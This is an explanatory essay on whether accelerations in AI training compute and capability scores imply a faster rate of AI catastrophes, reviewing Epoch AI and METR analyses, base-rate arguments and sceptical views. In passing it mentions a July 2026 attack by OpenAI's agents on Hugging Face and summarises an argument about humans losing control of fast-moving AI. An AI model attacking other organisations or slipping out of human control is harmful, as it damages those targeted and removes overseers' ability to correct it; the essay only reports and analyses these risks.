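# Whether breaks in AI capability and compute trends imply a break in the rate of catastrophes

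## What the inference claims

Since about 2010, the computation used to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models has grown faster than before, and since 2024 several measures of what the best models can do have also risen faster. Statisticians call a lasting change, at some date, in the process that generates a series of numbers a structural break. Some researchers and AI developers take these breaks as a sign that the danger from AI is growing faster, and some conclude that the record of past disasters no longer shows how often to expect the next one. Sceptics reply that a break in what goes into AI, or in what AI can do, need not change how often great harm occurs. The dispute is about the catastrophe rate, the expected number of catastrophes per year, which nobody can observe directly. Studies differ on what counts as a catastrophe.

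### Rates of rare events

A rate of 0.01 a year means one event per century on average, though the gaps between events can vary. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.01, the chance over ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Doubling the rate raises that chance to about 18%.

People estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting past events and dividing by the number of years. A past frequency used as a first estimate of the future is called a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of car insurers, who predict a driver's accidents from the past accidents of similar drivers. Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, applied the same method to global disasters. He defined a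 catastrophe as an event that kills 1% of the global population within a decade and found 11 since 1500, or about 0.02 a year. For events that kill 10%, the rate was 0.002 a year, or roughly a 5% chance over 25 years.

The division only yields a forecast if the process behind the old events hasn't changed. To check this, Steinhardt took a longer list that included smaller catastrophes, counted them by decade from 1500 to 1900, and ran two statistical tests. Neither could reject a constant rate, but with so few events that is weak support. His counts are also higher between 1850 and 1950, which he suspects is due to better records, and lower from the 1950s on. He called the analysis inconclusive about whether the rate varies. A constant rate was therefore a working assumption long before anyone raised AI as a reason to drop it.

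### Four kinds of series and two kinds of break

An input series records what goes into AI over time, chiefly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability series records how well the best systems do on tests. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. An exposure series records how many occasions there are for harm to arise, measured by counting, for example, users, attempted attacks, or running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). A harm series records harmful events, either counted or weighted by severity.

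Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If a million agents are running and each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the rate is 0.01 catastrophes a year. With ten million such agents, the rate is 0.1, even though no agent has become more capable.

Trends in capability and inputs can also diverge. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR put the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was confident that faster growth in training compute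 was not the cause. Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, objects that training is only one use of compute. Much of Anthropic's research runs on inference compute, the computation used to run finished models, and every leading developer has expanded that enormously. Whether an input series broke alongside the capability series therefore depends on which input one counts. A break in capability also doesn't establish a break in exposure, because Anthropic's staff use the models behind this acceleration and the public does not.

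A trend can break in two ways. A level break is a one-off jump, after which the series grows as it did before. A slope break is a change in how fast the series grows. The invented series below gains 10 points a year until year 3 and breaks between years 3 and 4.

| Year | No break | Level break | Slope break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
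| 4 | 130 | 150 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| 6 | 150 | 170 | 180 |

The level break leaves the series permanently 20 points above its old path, while the slope break widens the gap by 10 points every year. Both series have the same score in year 5, and an observer with only one or two data points after the break could easily mistake one type of break for the other.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The internal models that METR saw make that reading hard to defend. The size of the estimated change in growth also depends on where the break is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimates for two candidate dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5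 to 28.8 ECI points a year, and with the break one model later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

### The inference in premises

Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A series of training compute or AI capability broke at some date.
2. The catastrophe rate depends on that series in such a way that the break passes through to the rate.
3. Therefore the catastrophe rate broke.

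The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but some critics dispute that capability broke in any sense that matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts built on those benchmarks imply.

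The linking premise combines two claims, that capability affects the catastrophe rate and that nothing offsets that effect. Suppose better models double the number of attempted attacks on power grids, while defences built with the same models halve the share that succeed. Capability would affect both steps, but the rate of successful attacks would not change. A sceptic who expects this sort of offsetting can accept that capability matters, along with every measured break in compute and test scores, and still reject the conclusion. Sceptics cite older technologies in which capability jumped without a jump in disasters.

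Even if we reject the inference, the rate of catastrophes may have changed for some other reason, such as a large rise in the number of agents at work.

People argue about catastrophes indirectly, from trends in AI capability and compute, because the record of harms can settle so little. If catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of a year without one is 99%, and at 0.02 it is 98%. It would take about 300 consecutive years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes a more extreme version of the problem, in which another year without a world-ending event fits a model where everything turns out well and a model where everything is lost about equally, and so gives no reason to prefer either.

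### Three conclusions of different strength

"Past frequencies no longer apply" can mean that the old frequency is no longer a safe guide, that the rate has changed, or that the rate has risen. If a driver with ten years of accident records buys a much faster car, the insurer immediately has good reason to trust the old record less. But the driver's accident rate may not change, since the roads and speed limits are the same. If it does change, it could fall, because the new car may also have better brakes.

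A serious doubt that the process is the same is enough reason to stop relying on an old frequency. Many people on both sides have that doubt about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, among the best-known sceptics, argue that estimates from past observation are unreliable here because AI catastrophe has no reference class, or set of similar past cases to count. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, grants that AI with superhuman general abilities would be unprecedented but still collects reference classes, arguing that forecasters often do best to start from them. Steinhardt responds to the complaint that the present is too different by arguing that a base rate helps to show what is new about it. Many technologies have appeared since 1500 and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition, so he thinks the mere arrival of another one cannot move the estimate far.

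The claim that the rate has changed also requires evidence that a change in capability or compute causes a change in harm. Steinhardt raises the possibility that catastrophes arrive at a steady rate per doubling of the world economy, or per step of technological progress, rather than per calendar year. If so, any acceleration in growth or progress would raise the yearly rate by the same proportion. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. Steinhardt doubts that his data fit this idea, but he would like to see it analysed in more detail.

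A claim that the rate of catastrophes has risen also requires knowing the direction of AI's effect, and AI can both raise and lower the rate. Ball accepts that faster progress could significantly raise the risks from the top systems, in fields such as cryptography and chemical design. He adds that every leading developer relies on capable AI to monitor other AI, strengthen its computer security and carry out safety research. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and a capability series contains no information about it.

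An argument that the rate of catastrophes will rise need not rely on a break in AI trends. Steinhardt bases his on traits that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe: it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in groups. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance, over 25 years, of an event that kills a tenth of humanity. That figure is his personal judgement and does not depend on whether the capability trend broke.

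### Who draws the inference and who resists it

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's assessment in a post on 5 November 2026, the day the assessment came out. He wrote that the speed of AI progress matters for safety "since it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post in full. The quoted clause is the linking premise, and he offers no separate evidence for it in the post.

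McCandlish's wording concerns how fast risk grows, not how large it is. Suppose each point on a capability index added 0.0001 to the annual catastrophe rate. At 15 points a year, the rate would climb by 0.0015 annually, and at 30 points by 0.003. In this example, the rate was already climbing before capability sped up, so a constant rate estimated from the past was already out of date. "Determines" is also too strong, read literally. In the same post, McCandlish announces new steps to strengthen safety and security practices, which would be pointless if the pace of progress alone determined the risk.

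A measured acceleration does not by itself show how large the danger is, because a very small rate can double several times and still be small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. That date falls well inside the period of faster growth.

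Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further than McCandlish. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls its finding the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She ranks it well above the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and so gives a change in a capability series more weight than an actual entry in the harm series. Her reason is that the acceleration may compound, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Far more powerful systems could then arrive much sooner than most outside forecasters had projected. Her inference is about when dangerous systems will arrive, so a reader can accept it without believing that catastrophes are more frequent this year than last. Outsiders cannot fully check the underlying finding, since Anthropic redacted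 most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Neither McCandlish nor Cotra explains in these posts why speed itself should be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) gives one possible reason. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in technology and society. People need time to notice problems, understand them and respond, so faster change leaves them less control. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them, and a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad for them. AI Impacts also lists objections, including that AI will probably speed up risk detection and response too, and that anyone who predicts an event as rare as the destruction of humanity bears a heavy burden of proof.

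Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is the clearest statement of the opposing view. They describe "a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact" and hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. They argue that a better model has its effects after people make usable products, users learn them, and organisations and laws change, and that each step has its own speed limit. Because they expect slow and gradual impacts even while capabilities advance rapidly, they say a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more doubtful of their view.

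Their case has two parts, which they say overlap little. The slowness of products, users and institutions mainly supports their view of AI's economic effects. On safety, they rely mostly on the claim that people can keep AI systems under control without making them share human values, and that this is not especially hard. The distinction matters for the catastrophe rate because a criminal group can use a new model without the staff retraining and regulatory approval that a hospital needs. If harmful uses skip most of the slow steps, those steps offer little protection against them, and the sceptic's answer depends on how well control and defence keep up.

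## The break in training compute

Compute is the easiest to measure of the three drivers of AI progress (algorithms, data and compute), and researchers can trace it back furthest. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022.

If training compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, which is about 1.5 for a doubling time of 20 months and 4 for 6 months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million.

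### How Sevilla and colleagues built the series

The team collected 123 "milestone" systems from literature reviews, earlier datasets, heavily cited conference papers and personal suggestions. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be important in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the team used judgement to choose among them.

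Many papers do not state how much compute they used, so the team estimated it in two ways, both taken from Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018). One way is to count operations. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, needed 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Each pair is two operations, and training on an image takes about three times as many operations as processing it. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so its training took just under 5 × 10^17 operations.

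The other way to estimate the training compute is from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of their capacity, the total is again about 5 × 10^17 operations.

The two methods agree this well only when a paper gives enough detail. Epoch AI's own summary, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), says the team often assumed that chips ran at 10% of capacity and guessed the chip model from the year of publication. The team expects most estimates to be right within a factor of two, which is small in a series that rises by a factor of more than 10^19. A constant error would shift every point equally without changing the growth rate, so only an error that grew or shrank over the years could create a false break.

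To measure growth, the team fitted a line to the logarithms of the estimates in each era, because steady percentage growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They left out five systems with unusually low compute for their date. They then refitted each line on 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors.

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
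|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19, of all sizes | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022 | 72 "regular-scale" | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| September 2015–2022 | 16 "large-scale" | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

### How firm the breaks are

The slope break around 2010 is well supported. The longest doubling time in the range estimated for the later period, 9 months, is just over half the shortest in the range for the earlier period, 17 months. The early trend rests on only 19 systems spread over 58 years, but "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" predicts that adding more obscure old papers would make early growth look slightly slower, which would widen the break. OpenAI also found two eras when it extended its data back to 1959, with a doubling time of about two years before 2012, but this is not a fully independent check because the two datasets share many systems.

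The date of the break is less certain. Compute began growing faster at the transition but did not jump. Many people date the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) from AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because by then researchers were already training large models on graphics chips and several deep networks were performing very well. They based this choice on the history of the field and did not search the data for the best-fitting date. The doubling time is 5.6 months with a 2010 start and 5.7 months with a 2012 start, so the choice hardly affects the growth rate, but it would matter for matching this break with one in another series.

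The third era, of large-scale models, is the weakest part of the analysis, and Epoch AI calls the three-era division "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper. Starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system from late 2015, some companies trained models with compute far above the trend. The excess is given as 10 to 100 times in the paper's abstract, but as 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion.

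This may have been a level break. Training compute for ordinary models doubled at the same rate before and after 2016, while the largest models jumped ahead. The slower doubling among large models could be noise, since there are only 16 of them. The team also picked them by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match, though other thresholds gave similar growth rates. Their preferred explanation for the jump is that companies became willing to spend much more on flagship projects. They cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, cost $35 million.

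Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* used three times as much data to test for further breaks between 2010 and May 2024. It compared steady exponential growth with alternatives that allowed a change of slope, a jump or a rising growth rate, and penalised the more complex ones. For notable AI models in general, none of the alternatives fit the data reliably better than steady growth of about 4.1 times a year, although Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

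For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at release, a break improved the fit in every resample. The break was a slowdown to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Its exact date and size depend on how one treats AlphaGo's successors, but it is the best-supported break in frontier compute since 2010. If faster growth in compute is a sign that danger is growing faster, then this slowdown was a sign that danger was growing more slowly.

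### Why the 2018 estimate was faster

Amodei and Hernandez reported that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, which they rounded to about tenfold a year. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of about 40 billion in ten years, compared with about a million if it doubled every six months.

"AI and Compute" covers about 15 systems, chosen partly because they "used a lot of compute for their time". In its data, training compute rose by a factor of 300,000 in about five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

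To explain the difference, Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly the same years, September 2012 to December 2017. The doubling time was 3.7 months for all 31 systems, close to the 2018 figure, and 4.5 months without the large-scale models. They think Amodei and Hernandez fitted a single line through ordinary models in the early years and very large ones at the end, so a jump in level looked like a steeper slope. They accept that a single trend that slowed after 2017 could also explain the numbers.

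On either reading, the 3.4-month pace did not last. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest model of 2017. The growth rate estimated from five years of data on a handful of leading systems was far too high for the years that followed. The recent breaks in capability scores are based on less than five years of data.

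### Growth since 2022

The growth rate of training compute has changed little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. For 428 notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Neither figure indicates an upward break in 2024 or late 2025, when capability measures began rising faster.

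However, a rate averaged over many years can hide a recent change. For the 27 months from February 2022 alone, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. A doubling of the yearly growth factor could easily go unnoticed over such a short period.

The models trained with the most compute are also no longer reliably the best. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. Developers had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, as for post-training, which refines the result. From about September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before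 they answer, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

Training compute followed a similar pattern at other developers. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of five times a year would have produced about a 56-fold increase. The largest runs did keep growing. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times its estimate for GPT-4. But the models with the most compute were not always the most capable. OpenAI's August 2025 flagship was better than the previous one despite using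 less training compute, so compute would have been a misleading measure of the company's progress.

Epoch AI expected that decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Growth at the present rate will still be hard to sustain. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but if they don't, the next break in this series may be another slowdown.

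### What a training run leaves out

Each point in the series is the number of operations in one final training run. OpenAI chose this quantity in 2018 because it seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The chance of harm also depends on things the series leaves out.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency, the performance developers get from a given amount of compute, can let more groups train a dangerous model even if the world's largest training run doesn't grow. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, surpassed an older translation system after three years with 61 times less training compute. If the cost of training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon fell as quickly, a $100 million training run would cost less than $2 million three years later, and far more groups could afford it. Translation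 was an unusually fast case. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 17 months, a rate that would reduce the $100 million cost to about $23 million over three years.

The series also leaves out compute used after training. Reasoning models can use more compute on a hard problem, so an attacker with a large budget may get more out of a finished model than its developer saw in testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers began to use more compute for running models and for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. These changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

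Figures for training compute also leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Counting experiments, GPT-5 may well have needed more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the danger depends on how soon much stronger systems arrive, research spending could be a better early sign than the size of any one training run.

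Training compute doesn't measure how many copies of a model people run, though a thousandfold rise in copies can add more risk than a moderately better model would. The supply of chips gives a rough idea of how many copies could run. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. By this measure, growth in the capacity to run copies slowed just as growth in capability scores was speeding up. The measure is rough because companies also use the chips for training and can fit more copies of a smaller model on each one.

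Finally, the compute series doesn't show who can use a model. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that OpenAI's 2018 data cover only the best-funded projects and may be a poor guide to the compute available to a typical researcher. If a company trains a dangerous model and keeps it locked away, it adds a very large point to the series without helping criminals. If another developer later publishes a smaller model with the same abilities, criminals gain a great deal, but the new point is too small to stand out. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A break in harms that depend on malicious users would therefore be more likely to follow an open release than the largest training run.

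## The breaks in capability scores

Scores on tests of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, some fourteen years after training compute did. The best-documented case is the ECI. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record on release, and fitted a line with one bend to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a score of 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

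With only seventeen scores, these estimates are uncertain. The second slope could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the first (a 90% interval), and the bend could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The evidence favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1 on one criterion and by 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one. Both criteria count the date of the bend as a single extra parameter, but searching over thousands of dates makes it more likely that random noise will look like a bend, so the true odds are probably somewhat lower.

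Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From October 2024 the horizon grew 40% faster, so each doubling took about 70% as long as before.

The size of this break depends on which years one compares. In the data Epoch AI used, the best horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every eight months. Over the next 13 months it rose to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every four months. The growth rate roughly doubled if the comparison starts with GPT-4. But the horizon had doubled every six or seven months between a 2020 GPT-3 model and GPT-4, so including those years makes the later acceleration look smaller.

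### A jump as well as a bend

April 2024 is probably too early for the ECI break. Epoch AI's first analysis fitted two lines that had to meet at the break, so it could not represent a sudden jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other rises by 6.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. So the ECI had both a level break and a slope break. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a method that requires a continuous line would tend to put the bend months before any reasoning model came out.

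Between these two analyses, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* applied a harder test: which kind of curve best predicts scores that were not used to fit it. The test covered the ECI, the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and other models. The other five accelerate smoothly, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

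Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured its errors over the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only the main numbered releases of the largest developers, and the conclusions held in all four.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of lines predicted best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, though, several of the smooth curves predicted about as well. The test gives good evidence of acceleration but weaker evidence of a structural break, since a gradual speed-up could produce much the same scores.

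The two readings lead to different forecasts, because growth continues at its new rate after a slope break but keeps getting faster on a smoothly accelerating curve. The ECI has so far behaved more like a series with a single break. Record scores rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. Extended to early September, that line predicted a score of 165, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

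A single straight line fitted WeirdML scores best, with no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The result is weak evidence, because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

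Still, it points to a limitation of the other three, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Many of the skills relevant to catastrophe are hard to check, and programming tests don't measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work or deceive a group of people for months.

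### The break at Anthropic

The late-2025 break is in one company's scores. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. METR also drew on interviews and other internal data, and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this second figure very uncertain and thinks the true one could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

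METR gives reasons why the figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further as Anthropic automates more of its research. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

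The causes are harder to establish than the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but calls that figure highly uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work around 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the productivity of the whole company.

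Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them, so even readers of the full report might disagree about it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions make METR's work harder to check. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

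The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the same numbers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. On this account, the 2024 break in the industry's top scores was a break at OpenAI, which set most of the records for some time afterwards. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, and Anthropic then caught up. Each company sped up once, so the frontier's rate of progress has not doubled twice. Anthropic's break could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reached a year later, in which case AI coding assistants are not needed to explain it.

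Epoch AI's public scores support the claim about timing. The table shows the average ECI points each company gained per year over three periods, calculated from the first and last model in each period.

| Company | Up to about 130 | From there to about 150 | Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o of August 2024) | 21 (to GPT-5) | 17 (to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 11 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13 (to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22 (to Claude Fable 5) |

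These are rough figures from a few models. OpenAI's first number is low because GPT-4 was itself a large advance, and its second includes the one-off jump to reasoning models. Anthropic's last number relies heavily on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If we stop at Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier, the rate falls from 22 to 16. So the public scores alone cannot rule out one large step at the end. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against such a step, but outsiders cannot check them.

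nostalgebraist and METR may be less far apart than they seem. According to passages from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about what has driven progress since then. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its growth should settle at the new rate or slow down as the method matures. If AI assistance is the cause, the rate could keep rising in the way Cotra fears.

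Anthropic's version of the ECI shows a larger recent change than Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress on hard mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because he thinks agentic coding matters most for starting a feedback loop in AI research. Someone worried about other routes to catastrophe would have less reason to prefer it.

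### Whether the time horizon will level off

A series that is speeding up can still be on its way to a ceiling. Many processes follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. For the time horizon H, the simplest such curve is

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, m is the date at which the horizon reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. While H is far below K, it doubles at a nearly constant rate and looks just like exponential growth. Its proportional growth rate is r(1 − H/K), which has fallen to half its starting value by the midpoint. Someone looking at several years of steady doubling could therefore be looking at the lower half of a sigmoid.

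Under this formula, H can at most double once it has passed the midpoint. In its January 2026 table, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. If the midpoint had passed by then, the ceiling would be below 640 minutes, or just under 11 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Even with their wide error margins, these estimates are hard to reconcile with a sigmoid that had already begun to flatten in 2025. A sigmoid with a much higher ceiling fits well, but for now its predictions are almost the same as those of exponential growth.

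A single sigmoid also can't explain why the horizon began growing faster in October 2024, because its proportional growth rate only ever falls. The sum of two sigmoids can, if gains from pre-training were flattening just as gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning began to grow quickly. The total would grow faster as the second curve became dominant, then slow as that curve approached its ceiling. On this account, the 2024 break is real but the new pace won't last. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't test this account, since none of the eight curves is S-shaped.

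Todd reports that many people instead expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. They reason that a model that can plan and correct errors well enough to complete a task of several weeks should also be able to handle one of several months.

METR's next measurements may not show which forecast is right, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and that is the range where the forecasts diverge. METR has since assessed public models again, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

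### Sudden jumps on a single test

Scores on individual benchmarks can change far more abruptly than any index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

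Percentages exaggerate how sudden this was. A test score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so steady improvement tends to produce a score that rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. One way to correct for this is to use the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the test that a model gets right. On that scale the three scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The gain was about 1.1 a month between the first two scores and about 1.0 a month between the last two. Three scores from three different models can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with steady progress.

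The score also depends on the harness, the software through which a model receives the test and acts on it. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory-management features. The change of harness added 6.4 to the log-odds, more than the 5.8 that separates GPT-6 Astra from the best model in March. Log-odds magnify small differences near 100%, so the exact comparison means little. Even so, if one group had recorded the March score and another the higher September score, the change of harness would have looked like a burst of progress.

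The higher score still matters for risk. Criminals and companies will use the best software they can find, so a better harness can increase what a model can do in the world without any new training. But anyone who wants to date a break in the models themselves has to hold the harness fixed.

### Scores without equal units

Any claim about a slope assumes that equal gains in score represent equal gains in capability. But going from 120 to 130 on the ECI may not be as big a gain in capability as going from 150 to 160. If each point represents less capability further up the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

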